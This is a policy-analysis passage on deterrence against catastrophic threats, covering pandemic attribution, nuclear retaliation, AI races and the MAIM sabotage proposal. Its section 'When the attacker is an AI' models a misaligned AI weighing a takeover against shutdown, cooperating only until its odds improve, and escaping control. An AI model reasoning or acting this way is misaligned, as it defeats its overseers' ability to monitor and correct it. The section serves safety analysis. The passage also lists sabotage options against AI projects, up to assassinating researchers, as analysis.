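The chance of retaliation is *f* × *k* × *w*, where *f* is the chance that usable forces and someone with authority over them survive for long enough, *k* is the chance that the survivors then identify the attacker convincingly while they can still act, and *w* is the chance that they then decide to retaliate. If a hypothetical missile attack has a 90 percent chance of destroying the victim's forces, *f* is 0.1. With *k* at 1 and *w* at 0.9, the chance of retaliation is 9 percent. A hypothetical pandemic almost certainly leaves the forces intact at first but gives the victims only a one-in-ten chance of identifying the attacker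 in time. With *f* at 0.95, *k* at 0.1 and *w* at 0.9, the chance of retaliation is again about 9 percent.

In the pandemic example, making the forces certain to survive would raise the chance of retaliation by less than half a percentage point. Increasing the chance of identifying the attacker from 10 to 50 percent would raise the chance of retaliation to 43 percent.

*k* may be higher for a global pandemic than past cases suggest. Almost every government would be a victim, so many intelligence services would be searching for the attacker. People who had helped the attacker without knowing the plan might talk once their own relatives began to die. But many would have motives to lie, and a disease that kept investigators at home would slow the search.

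### American threats and nuclear-armed attackers

The United States has long threatened severe retaliation for biological attacks. *Addressing Biocrises After COVID-19* (Mauroni, 2021) reports that Roosevelt and Churchill announced early in the Second World War that they would answer Axis use of biological weapons in kind, and that American presidents kept a policy of retaliating with such weapons until Richard Nixon renounced them in 1969. After that, the United States relied on nuclear weapons to threaten retaliation for biological attacks.

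The best-known threat came before the 1991 Gulf War. In a letter dated 5 January, President George H. W. Bush told Saddam Hussein that the United States would not tolerate the use of chemical or biological weapons. "You and your country will pay a terrible price", he wrote, if Saddam ordered such acts. Bush did not mention nuclear weapons. His secretary of state, James Baker, later wrote that he had deliberately led the Iraqis to believe they might face nuclear retaliation, although Bush had privately decided not to answer a chemical attack with nuclear weapons.

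Iraq had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents but used none of them. The evidence that deterrence by punishment worked is ambiguous. In his letter, Bush also warned against destroying Kuwait's oil fields, but Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 wells. Saddam may have held back his biological weapons because he feared for his regime, or because he doubted that they would be much use. The agents were also not contagious, so his restraint is weak evidence about whether the threat of retaliation would deter someone considering a pandemic attack.

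More recent policy is vaguer. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised not to use nuclear weapons against states that have none and that honour their obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. For all other states, it kept open "a narrow range of contingencies" in which nuclear weapons might help deter non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects. Starting a pandemic that killed millions would presumably count as such an attack. *Deterrence without destruction* (Siegmann, 2024) says that Britain, France and Russia also reserve the right to use nuclear weapons to deter attacks of this kind.

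American officials have since put more emphasis on denial. In March 2026, they presented a new framework for deterring biological weapons. DTRA, the Pentagon's agency for countering weapons of mass destruction, described its core as a "denial defense" that would convince adversaries they had nothing to gain. Punishment remains part of the policy. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues report that the Defense Department treats attribution as a key element of both denial and punishment, but they write that the threat of nuclear retaliation "may or may not be credible".

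American nuclear threats are least credible against the states the 2022 policy still exposes to them. An administration that keeps its promise to non-nuclear states directs its remaining nuclear threats mostly at countries with nuclear weapons. Iraq could not have answered an American nuclear strike in kind in 1991, but Russia or China could. Retaliating against a nuclear-armed country could add a nuclear war to the pandemic.

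Doubt about who was responsible makes this worse. If the evidence gave a 70 percent chance that a particular nuclear power had released the disease, a president who struck it would be accepting a 30 percent chance of starting a nuclear war with an innocent country. Siegmann concludes that deterrence by punishment doesn't apply to biological weapons, because nuclear deterrence depends on quick attribution. That goes too far, since economic sanctions, sabotage and conventional force all require less certainty than a nuclear strike. But they would do less to deter a state that expected to gain a lot.

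Mauroni reaches the opposite conclusion, that punishment should remain the main American deterrent. He argues mostly that defence is a weak alternative, because there are too many possible agents and too many unprotected cities for any defence to persuade an attacker that the attack would fail. That may be true, but it does not make punishment effective. He also needs to explain how the victims would identify the attacker, and he does not.

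### Whether better attribution can restore the threat

Yelena Biberman, a political scientist at Skidmore College, makes the strongest claim against deterrence in *Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology*. She starts from nuclear strategist Herman Kahn's view that a country deters by showing it is ready and willing to absorb a first strike and then retaliate. She argues that genetically engineered weapons are "nearly impossible to deter" because they are so variable and so hard to detect and attribute.

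Biberman writes that it is very hard to prepare countermeasures against engineered biological weapons because they could take countless forms, whereas nuclear weapons come in two main types. Victims might not notice a biological attack when it happened, while a nuclear explosion is visible for miles. They might also be unable to trace the attack afterwards, because weapons research can look like ordinary medical science. She cites a count of at least 69 maximum-containment laboratories in operation, under construction or planned. Of the 27 countries known to have them, only one had effective oversight of research that could serve both peaceful and hostile purposes. She concludes that the only remaining option is an unprecedented effort at international arms control.

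Of these difficulties, attribution is the most serious for punishment. Variety is mainly a problem for denial, because a government can punish whoever released a disease without having a vaccine against it. Late detection leaves the victims less time, which matters a great deal in a Wildfire pandemic. *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence* (DiEuliis and Giordano, 2026) lists much the same features, including concealed development, delayed effects and doubtful attribution, but draws a different conclusion, that denial alone is not enough.

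In earlier work, Biberman (2021) argued that a state with genetic weapons must choose between keeping them secret for a surprise attack and revealing them to deter others. If it reveals them, it becomes an obvious suspect as soon as a strange disease appears. This does not protect against a state that wants only surprise, which would have no reason to reveal its weapons.

In a chapter of *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, a collection by Bertherat, Krasny and colleagues, the biosecurity researcher Gregory Lewis argues that states find biological weapons attractive partly because they could use them without being blamed. A state that expects to be exposed loses that advantage and may decide not to develop the weapons at all.

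Lewis estimates that effective attribution would probably reduce biological weapons activity worldwide by 10 to 25 percent, though he admits that he is speculating. The upper figure comes from his guesses that about half of the incentive to pursue biological weapons comes from the prospect of covert attack, and that attribution could remove at most half of that share. His estimate covers all biological weapons activity by states, most of which has nothing to do with ending civilization.

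The remainder includes attackers who do not mind being discovered, such as a state that openly threatens to use the weapons, or terrorists who want the credit. It also includes governments that misjudge their interests. Lewis suspects that dictatorships built around one person are more likely both to seek biological weapons and to miscalculate.

The technology for attribution has improved. Laboratories assemble DNA in characteristic ways that software can be trained to recognize. In a 2020 competition that Sherwood-Randall and colleagues describe, a machine-learning system identified the correct laboratory for 81.9 percent of engineered DNA sequences. The sequences came from the small rings of DNA that researchers routinely use as tools, not from dangerous pathogens. Such software can recognize only laboratories whose work it was trained on, and those that handle the most dangerous pathogens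 are largely missing from public collections.

Tracing a pathogen to a laboratory might not show whom to retaliate against, because someone else could have stolen the laboratory's work or copied its style. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues add that nobody yet knows whether AI will make it easier to hide a laboratory's traces. They find that the United States still lacks a system that combines genetic, medical and intelligence data quickly enough to establish responsibility.

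Lewis argues that attribution can deter without being reliable. An attacker who knows investigators might trace a weapon has to spend money and effort hiding its origin, and may have to accept a less effective weapon. The attacker also cannot be sure what secret methods the investigators have. Lewis calls this "deterrence by difficulty". The effect should be greatest on cautious governments with a lot to lose, and least on someone who expects to die in the attack.

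The victim's power also matters. Lewis notes that the United States could punish an attacker based on evidence it never published, while a weaker country would need to persuade allies to act for it. In a global pandemic, those allies would be struggling to keep their own societies running, so a weak country's threat would deter attackers much less.

A government could try to make up for slow attribution by promising to retaliate on weaker evidence, which would make punishment more likely for the guilty. Esvelt warns that this would also invite false-flag attacks, in which someone releases a disease and plants evidence against a rival to start a war between other countries. He would rather governments improve their forensic and intelligence methods and let potential attackers know about them.

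### Four kinds of attacker

How much attribution helps depends on who is considering an attack. Esvelt sorts possible adversaries into four groups by what they might want from a disease that could cause a pandemic. The numbers are his 2022 estimates.

| Group | Number | Main interest | Can threats deter them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful nations | Fewer than 15 | Knowledge | Yes |
| Rogue states | Fewer than 10 | Deterrence | Yes |
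| Extremists | More than 1,000 | Coercion | Somewhat |
| Zealots | More than 1,000 | Mass death | No |

A disease that spreads slowly and infects both sides has little military use for powerful nations. Esvelt thinks that most of their research in this area is well meant, and that the main danger is that it will give less scrupulous people the knowledge they need. Rogue states might want such a disease as a cheap substitute for nuclear weapons to deter an invasion, but they would have trouble proving that it worked. Extremists want to force concessions and have less to lose than a government, but they need someone left to grant those concessions, which gives them a reason not to carry out the threat.

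Zealots are different because they seek such a disease in order to release it. The zealots Esvelt describes include cults such as Aum Shinrikyo, people who want to bring down industrial society, radical ecologists who want far fewer humans, and terrorists who will use any means to kill their enemies. He thinks nothing can deter them except convincing evidence that any attack they could make would fail. This deterrence by denial would depend on protective equipment and early detection that the world does not yet have.

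His flat "no" is a little too strong. The previous section described groups that hoped to survive the catastrophe they planned, and a terrorist who hates one enemy may still care about his own people, whom a pandemic would also reach. Mauroni argues that threats of retaliation can deter terrorist organizations, which have leaders and often state sponsors. Such actors are better described as extremists in Esvelt's sense or as borderline cases. A lone zealot with no organization, no demands and no wish to survive cannot be deterred by retaliation.

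In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "apocalyptic residual" for the actors who would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. Most people respond to money, comfort, status and fear of punishment, but in a large enough population a few do not. Bostrom argued that this residual has done limited harm so far because few people have had the resources to destroy a city or a country. If some future technology made mass destruction easy, he thought, even a few such actors would make disaster very likely.

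Bostrom's residual consists of people who would attack whatever the consequences for themselves. It overlaps with Esvelt's zealots, who aim to cause mass death. Threats of punishment fail against the residual almost by definition. They could still deter others who are tempted to attack, but how much that helps depends on how many people are capable of carrying out an attack.

Suppose that 10,000 people could release a civilization-ending disease, and that over some period each has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of trying. The chance that at least one of them tries is

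1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63 percent

If threats of punishment dissuaded half of those who would otherwise try, the chance would fall to 39 percent. If they dissuaded nine out of ten, it would fall to just under 10 percent, but that would be hard to achieve because the easiest people to dissuade are those with the most to lose. If only ten people were capable of the attack, the chance would be about 0.1 percent even without threats. Restricting access to the weapon can therefore reduce the chance more than making the punishment worse.

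Nobody knows how many people would act on apocalyptic beliefs. In the same collection as Lewis's chapter, Yassif, Korol and Kane quote a specialist's remark that there were once 3,000 named apocalyptic groups around the world. Most such groups have never tried to cause an apocalypse, so the figure shows that the beliefs are common but is little help in estimating how many people would act on them.

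Esvelt argues that if researchers publicly identified a virus capable of causing a new pandemic, 1 percent per year would be a conservative estimate of the chance that a zealot would release it. At that rate, the chance of a release within 50 years would be about 40 percent. But he based the estimate on only a handful of historical figures who combined technical training with a wish for mass death, so the true rate could be much lower or higher.

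Punishment may still deter the people whose work a zealot depends on. Esvelt proposes making anyone who discloses a pandemic-capable agent liable if the disclosure leads to a catastrophe, even when somebody else misuses the information. He suggests a threshold of perhaps ten million deaths. Scientists and their employers have careers, money and reputations to protect, so they respond to incentives that a zealot ignores.

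Esvelt would also require research institutions to insure themselves in advance, which matters because a pandemic might leave no court to hear a case against them. Insurers would charge more for dangerous work, and institutions would have to pay the premium before any pandemic, while courts and insurers still existed.

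## Global takeover and threats that must act before it succeeds

After a global takeover, the survivors would probably know who had won, but they would no longer have forces that could reach the victor. This differs from a pandemic attack, whose victims might still have working missiles but not know where to aim them.

The hardest forces for an attacker to remove are nuclear ones, because a few surviving weapons can destroy several cities.

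### The disarming first strike

A disarming first strike is a surprise attack on an enemy's nuclear forces, meant to leave too few for serious retaliation. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) explains that such a strike could start and end a war between great powers within hours. The attacker would still have weapons in reserve, and the victim, unable to retaliate, would have to accept the attacker's terms.

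Bostrom called one version of this danger a "safe first strike" in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He imagined an alternate history in which a nuclear power could destroy its rival's arsenal at little risk to itself, perhaps because submarines were easy to track. Two governments might then go to war even if neither wanted to conquer the other, because each would know that the other could disarm it at any moment and that striking first was its only sure protection.

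The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not use its monopoly to subdue the Soviet Union. But a strike would not have been safe, because the American arsenal was small and Soviet troops could have overrun much of Western Europe in response. The case is therefore only mildly reassuring about how a state that could safely strike first would behave.

To take over the world, a state that had disarmed one rival would also have to disarm the other nuclear states and permanently stop every other country from rebuilding its forces. No state has come close to being able to do this. The recent debate is about whether artificial intelligence could make it possible.

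### Whether AI could find and disable every weapon

In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) ask whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) will break mutually assured destruction, the balance that kept the superpowers from total war. AGI is AI that can do any mental work people can do. Mutually assured destruction depends on both sides having a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

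*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes how AI might undermine nuclear retaliation. AI-based intelligence could reveal the positions of warheads, land-based missiles and submarines. Autonomous weapons could attack those forces, or the command systems that control them, before anyone had time to respond. AI might also improve missile defences enough to stop the few missiles that survived.

Defenders have answers to each of these threats, many of them familiar from the Cold War.

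| Target | How AI might help the attacker | What the defender could do |
|---|---|---|
| Submarines | Combine faint signals from many sensors | Build quieter boats, use decoys, patrol wider areas |
| Mobile missiles | Search satellite images fast enough to follow each launcher | Move more often, use decoys and tunnels |
| Command systems | Find software flaws, forge warnings or orders | Cut networks off from outside, prepare backup commanders |
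| Missiles in flight | Guide interceptors more accurately | Add warheads and decoys, vary the routes |

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), doubts that even an early superintelligence, an AI that surpasses people in every strategically important field, could overcome all these defences before rivals noticed and intervened. He notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that nuclear command systems can run on networks with no outside connection, which protects them from disabling cyberattacks. He expects that a more speculative plan, using miniature drones to block missile launchers with small explosions, would miss some launchers and leave perhaps dozens of warheads ready for retaliation.

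Rodriguez (2026), in *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, interviews two specialists at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace who also think that nuclear deterrence will probably survive. But even without a disarming strike, they expect AI to encourage arms races and riskier military postures, and to leave leaders dangerously little time to decide.

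Simple arithmetic supports the sceptics. Suppose a country has 300 launchers, counting each submarine as one, and an attacker has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each. The attacker would miss three on average, and its chance of destroying all 300 is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of destroying them all, it would need about a 99.96 percent chance against each. A single missed submarine could carry dozens of warheads.

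However, the chances would not be independent if AI exposed a weakness that many launchers shared. A new method of detecting submarines could endanger a whole fleet, and an attacker who exploited a flaw in the system that transmits launch orders could block a launch without damaging any missiles. A disarming strike that exploits a shared weakness is therefore more plausible than one that must succeed separately against hundreds of launchers.

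Generous and colleagues recommend preparing many different ways to retaliate, including some that the United States developed but chose not to deploy, because a single discovery would be unlikely to defeat them all. They doubt that existing forces could adapt in time. Construction of the first Columbia-class missile submarine formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the navy plans to keep the class in service until late in the century. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. Generous and colleagues admit that constantly developing new ways to retaliate could start a destabilizing arms race.

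*Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* also suggests that rivals may be able to restore the balance with the same technologies that threaten it, although it is not yet clear how. They are most likely to succeed if they have similar AI, because better hiding can then keep pace with better searching. A state whose AI was far behind might not know which search methods it had to hide from.

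The main disagreement is over how large a lead anyone could gain. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, spread unevenly across fields, so no single moment would give one country absolute dominance. New weapons would also take years to test and manufacture.

Past breakthroughs give some reason to doubt that progress will be so gradual. Generous and colleagues calculate that, at the rate of improvement between 1994 and 2016, predictions of the most complex protein structures would have become nearly as accurate as laboratory measurements only in the 2070s. The AI system AlphaFold reached that level decades earlier. Finding submarines requires sensors in the sea as well as better analysis, but a comparable jump in detection would leave no time to build a new fleet.

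A government that fears losing its deterrent may take dangerous action long before it loses it. RAND (2018) warned that today's nuclear balance depends on several conditions that may not hold as machines take over more human tasks. *Against racing to AGI* adds that the mere impression that a rival could locate nuclear forces might undermine deterrence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) explains that such impressions could be badly wrong because AI capabilities are much harder to measure than numbers of aircraft and missiles. Rivals will therefore probably disagree about how AI has changed the balance of power.

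The Soviet Union faced a similar uncertainty and built a computer program, VRYAN, to assess the risk of an American first strike. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) mentions VRYAN in a discussion of automation, which also gives the fear of losing command systems as a reason for dead-hand systems that retaliate automatically.

### A race in which the loser cannot retaliate

If a decisive lead in AI gave a state power over its rivals, it might not need a first strike to disarm them. Tan's threshold formula, used earlier, comes from a comparison with a nuclear standoff, but Tan mainly studies two states racing to deploy AGI. The first to deploy an AGI that does what its makers intend would dominate the other militarily, politically and economically, while an AGI that escaped control would ruin both.

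Tan calls the state that deploys first the leader and the other the follower. Here π is the probability that the AGI works as intended, *V* its value, *S* the follower's share of that value, *D* the loss each state suffers if the AGI goes wrong, and *I* the leader's cost of deployment. The two states can expect:

Leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines because holding back does not protect the follower. When a state compares leading with following, that loss cancels out. Leading is better once *V* exceeds

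I / ((1 − 2S)π)

This racing threshold does not contain *D*, so making the catastrophe worse does nothing to discourage deployment. A state that cared only about whether deployment was worth more than nothing would wait for a much higher value:

(I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

Suppose deploying an AGI costs 1 unit, each state loses 100 in a catastrophe, the AGI has an even chance of working, and the winner takes the whole prize. The racing threshold is then a prize worth 2 units, but deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 102. If the prize is worth 50, the leader expects to lose 26 units and the follower 50, so each state would rather lead, even at a loss. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". Doubling the loss from a catastrophe widens it from 2–102 to 2–202.

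In a nuclear standoff, a state stays safe by holding back, because attacking risks retaliation. Tan finds no equivalent second strike in the AI race. The follower cannot make the leader's position worse, because the follower is powerless if the leader's AGI works, and both states are already ruined if the AGI fails.

This result depends heavily on Tan's assumption that if a state waits, its rival will deploy an equally dangerous AGI, so waiting neither avoids the catastrophe nor buys time for safety research. If waiting led the rival to wait as well, both would avoid the expected loss of 50, and deploying would make sense only above 102. Tan notes that a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon allows stable cooperation when the danger from AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Their model covers the decision whether to start racing, whereas Tan's begins with the race under way. Which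 model is more realistic depends on whether governments can still influence each other's choices.

The follower's inability to retaliate is also an assumption. The formula can be extended, as the nuclear one was earlier, with a chance *r* that the follower retaliates after the leader succeeds, costing the leader *R*. If the winner takes everything, the racing threshold becomes

I/π + rR

A 10 percent chance of losing 100 units to retaliation raises the threshold from 2 to 12. Tan's conclusion therefore depends heavily on whether submarines and missiles would survive a rival's AGI.

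A state whose nuclear weapons survived might still not use them to stop a takeover. If it launched them merely because a rival had deployed an AGI, it would be inviting its own destruction. The rival could also extend its power gradually, so that no single step seemed worth a nuclear war. Even so, a country that could still deter an invasion would not yet have lost its independence, so the takeover would be incomplete.

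Tan's other remedy is for the winner to share the AGI's value with the follower. In the example, the follower would need about 49.5 percent of it to raise the racing threshold to 202, the level at which deployment would benefit the two states taken together. But the winner would have to hand over that share after becoming too powerful to punish. Delaney sees the same difficulty with an American promise not to use a decisive advantage against China. Once the United States had that advantage, the usual international pressure could no longer hold it to the promise.

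### Making the threat take effect earlier

If nobody can punish a takeover once it succeeds, a government can try to penalize the attempt while it is still under way. Tan proposes this for AI developers, who would deposit money before deployment and forfeit it if they released an AGI without independent safety certification, even if no harm followed. In Tan's model, the deposit would have to be twice each state's loss from global ruin to fully correct the incentive to deploy too soon. Nobody could pay that, but a smaller deposit would still raise the racing threshold.

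States have no court that could hold such a deposit. They could instead threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance before it succeeds. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes this form of deterrence and calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the AI data company Scale AI at the time.

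In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write that a state with sole control of superintelligence could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else and might overcome nuclear deterrence. If it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger. Other states would therefore have reason to intervene whether they expected that state to keep control of the system or lose it.

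States would watch rival projects for signs of danger. The clearest trigger for action is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research fully autonomously and each generation designs the next. Hendrycks and Khoja think this could turn a small lead into an insurmountable one, and that people would be most likely to lose control of AI at this stage.

A state that saw such a project would protest and then apply increasing pressure. Espionage comes first, since a state has to understand a project before it can disrupt it. Delaney lists more aggressive actions that China might take against an American project, in order of severity:

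1. cyberattacks on training runs and data centres;
2. sabotage that is hard to trace, such as paying criminals to cut cables or damage power connections;
3. frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers;
4. conventional missile strikes on data centres and the electricity grid;
5. tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure;
6. nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulses would destroy electronics across much of the country.

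He thinks China would be much less likely to take the later steps than the earlier ones. Ideally China would take none of them, because the United States would expect sabotage and so would slow down and negotiate limits both sides could verify.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage is feasible because advanced AI depends on billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are hard to hide or bury. The supply chain for the best chips is fragile, and security at most AI companies is lax. They advise states not to protect their projects so heavily that rivals suspect they are preparing a bid for dominance. The original proposal also recommends building data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people.

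MAIM combines denial with punishment. Corrupting a training run or destroying a data centre is denial, because it makes the bid fail. Hendrycks and Khoja accordingly describe MAIM as preemption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The punishment comes from the valuable property that a missile strike also destroys, and from the threat of further escalation, which puts much more than the AI project at risk. The states making the threat can inflict this punishment because they still have their armed forces.

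Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, since the risk of sabotage discourages a project no matter who the saboteur is. That is true of denial, but less true of the escalating pressure, which is supposed to show a rival that it has crossed a line. If a data centre burns down and its owner blames faulty wiring, the owner has received no warning. Even an owner who suspects sabotage cannot negotiate with an unknown saboteur.

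### Recognizing a bid for dominance

Critics first question whether states could tell when to act. *AI Frontiers' Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem (2025)*, a commentary by Jason Ross Arnold, identifies four difficulties. Chips, data centres and computing power may be poor guides to progress, because a better algorithm can achieve more with less. A breakthrough may come too quickly for spies to report it. Research may be spread over many laboratories and sites. The spying that MAIM requires could also raise tensions, especially since a government that watches a rival's research may steal it.

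Arnold's best example is DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. DeepSeek developed the model at far lower cost than comparable American systems, partly through better algorithms. An intelligence service watching only for giant data centres could have missed it.

A state that missed a rival's real bid for dominance might lose its independence, and one that attacked a harmless project might start a war. Suppose a rival has 200 large AI projects, ten of which are real bids for dominance, and an intelligence service flags 80 percent of the real bids and 10 percent of the harmless projects. It would flag eight real bids and 19 harmless projects, so about 70 percent of its alarms would be false, and it would still miss two real bids. These figures are invented, but they show that a service can judge most projects correctly and still be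 wrong about most of those it flags.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They argue that frightened governments would consider sabotage anyway, and that agreed inspections would at least reduce the mistakes. They also expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to respond. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks rejecting MAIM would remove the danger, but it is less reassuring about MAIM's early years, when states would have to rely on espionage because the inspections would not yet exist.

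A related objection is that MAIM lacks clear red lines, the thresholds beyond which a state would act. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but automation of AI research can increase gradually. Delaney notes that the United States could expand its training runs so slowly that China would never see a reason to strike on any particular day.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can tolerate some ambiguity. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could lead to a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Russia does not know exactly what would make NATO shoot one down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew NATO never would.

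The comparison with the power grid is weaker than it looks. Rivals may have left the grid alone for reasons other than fear of retaliation. Everyone would also notice a national blackout, whereas automated research could continue for months in an ordinary-looking building. Ambiguity about how a state would respond to a visible act is easier to manage than ambiguity about whether the act has happened.

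Mazarr points out that a state that already had superintelligence might be able to block sabotage. Rivals would therefore have to act early, when the evidence was weakest.

### Deterring the race or starting a war

Even a clear and credible threat might not outweigh what a state hopes to gain. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on MAIM, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that a state loses its AI programme whether it stops voluntarily or suffers an attack, so it may as well keep going and hope to avoid sabotage.

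Suppose a successful takeover is worth 1,000 units, an attempt costs 10, and rivals have a 90 percent chance of stopping it. The attempt is still worth 90 units on average, which is 10 percent of 1,000 minus the cost of 10. If failure costs nothing more, the chance of sabotage would have to exceed 99 percent to make the attempt unprofitable. If being stopped also costs 100 units in destroyed property and sanctions, the attempt only breaks even, and an agreement to develop AI slowly that was worth 50 units would be better. MAIM therefore needs sabotage, further penalties and a worthwhile agreement, because sabotage alone would have to be almost perfect.

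Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money protecting its project, which would slow it down, and it might avoid the riskiest methods if those were the most likely to provoke sabotage. They also doubt that any state would continue at all costs against a strong response. But these benefits are more modest than preventing a takeover, and a rival that completely protected its project would no longer face the threat of sabotage.

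Hendrycks and Khoja report that Peter Wildeford and Delaney question whether the United States or China could gain a decisive lead in AI, since the two countries appeared to be only months apart. If neither could, racing would offer less, but so would sabotage, and there would be less reason to risk it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion could quickly turn a lead of a few months into a much larger one.

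The most serious objection is that sabotage could start the kind of war deterrence is supposed to prevent. Mazarr writes that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He and his RAND colleagues warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which both sides study ambiguous evidence and fear waiting too long. Arnold writes that in this situation a state that expects sabotage may decide to sabotage its rival first.

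Part of the disagreement is over how many targets matter. Hendrycks and Khoja focus on the few very large data centres that train the most advanced systems, while Mazarr counts a much wider network. A few early strikes might delay a project without an all-out attack, but Delaney warns that the United States could move its work into fortified underground sites or spread training across many places. Either measure would make limited sabotage less effective and push an attacker towards more destructive methods.

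Hendrycks and Khoja regard sabotage as self-defence, because a bid for total dominance can itself be considered an act of war. The state under attack would probably disagree. Delaney notes that AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power, so an attack could seem more aggressive than its planners intended. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford writes that MAIM's supporters reason that the United States would rather accept limits on AI than fight China. That is a plausible judgement of American interests, but leaders under attack may worry more about looking weak.

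RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* gives some support to the prediction that states would turn to sabotage. Its simplest model treats the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does. Cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but the two sides end up sabotaging each other. The model does not support the view that sabotage would be safe, and the states in it fail to deter each other.

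Delaney divides the case for MAIM into three claims and estimates the chance of each, assuming that the earlier ones hold. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 percent chance that China would then delay American AI development by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war:

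0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25 percent

These are one researcher's judgements, and he calls for more work on them. He also estimated whether MAIM would slow a unilateral American project, which is easier than keeping every state from dominance for decades. The one-in-four chance is much too low to rely on, though it is too high to ignore.

RAND researchers have proposed making countries harder to disarm instead. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, because nuclear peace came from each side's inability to strike first successfully, not from constant threats to do so. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also disperse and protect its own systems and keep enough means of retaliation that no attacker could expect to escape it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger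 and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends a more resilient AI industry and ways to counter a rival's new AI-based weapons.

These proposals conflict with MAIM over whether AI projects should be easy to sabotage. Protected projects would give rivals less reason to strike first, but they would be harder to stop if one threatened everyone else. Mazarr's approach is safer if he is right that no country can suddenly gain overwhelming power, but otherwise states may need the ability to sabotage that his approach would take away.

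### When the attacker is an AI

A misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, might attempt a takeover on its own behalf. Generous and colleagues doubt that threats would deter such an AI. They recommend monitoring AI systems closely, studying rogue AI on an isolated machine and training teams to respond if one escapes.

An AI can have something to lose even without human feelings. If it tried to seize power, it would presumably do so to achieve some goal, and it could pursue most goals better if it kept running. If the attempt failed, its developers could shut it down or retrain it to pursue something else. An AI capable of planning a takeover should be able to account for that loss.

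Suppose an AI values complete control at 100 units, operating under human supervision at 20, and being shut down at zero. If a failed takeover leads to shutdown, an attempt with a 10 percent chance of success is worth 10 units on average, so the AI does better by cooperating. It would attack only if its chance of success exceeded 20 percent. Better monitoring would lower that chance, and the threat of shutdown would be unusually credible, because operators would lose little by switching off a system that had just tried to overpower them.

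Whether an AI would attack depends heavily on what it expects if it behaves well. If its developers plan to replace it next month, continued cooperation might be worth only 1 unit to it, and a 2 percent chance of success would make an attack worthwhile. Threatening to shut down a rebellious AI does little to deter it if a cooperative one would be shut down too. Developers who wanted to deter a takeover would need to make cooperation worth something to the AI, which is hard when they do not know its goals.

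The AI might also cooperate only until its chances of success improved. Deterrence would then give its developers time to discover the problem, but would not remove it. If an AI cared little about its own survival because other copies would carry on with the same goal, the threat of shutdown would not deter it. Once an AI had spread beyond its developers' control, as Generous and colleagues fear, the threat would lose most of its force.

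Generous and colleagues worry that developers train AI systems on public descriptions of the methods used to catch those systems. They compare this to giving an adversary one's war plans. But an AI that knew nothing about those methods might overestimate its chance of success and launch an attack that better information would have deterred. Developers could reveal that they monitor their systems closely and test them often, while keeping the details secret.

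Threats against the people who build an AI do not depend on how the AI itself would respond. A government considering an intelligence recursion would have an economy, alliances and data centres to lose, and other states could threaten all of these before the AI could take over. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that even the country's allies would object, because a loss of control would endanger them too.

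## Collapse, and attacks that would also ruin the attacker

A society can break down while its weapons still work. Suppose an attack destroys the power grid, stops food deliveries and leaves the government in control of only a few bases, but misses several missile submarines and some of the commanders who could direct them. The country could still retaliate until command, supplies or maintenance failed, or the crews no longer had reasons to stay at their posts.

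### How long a crippled force could act

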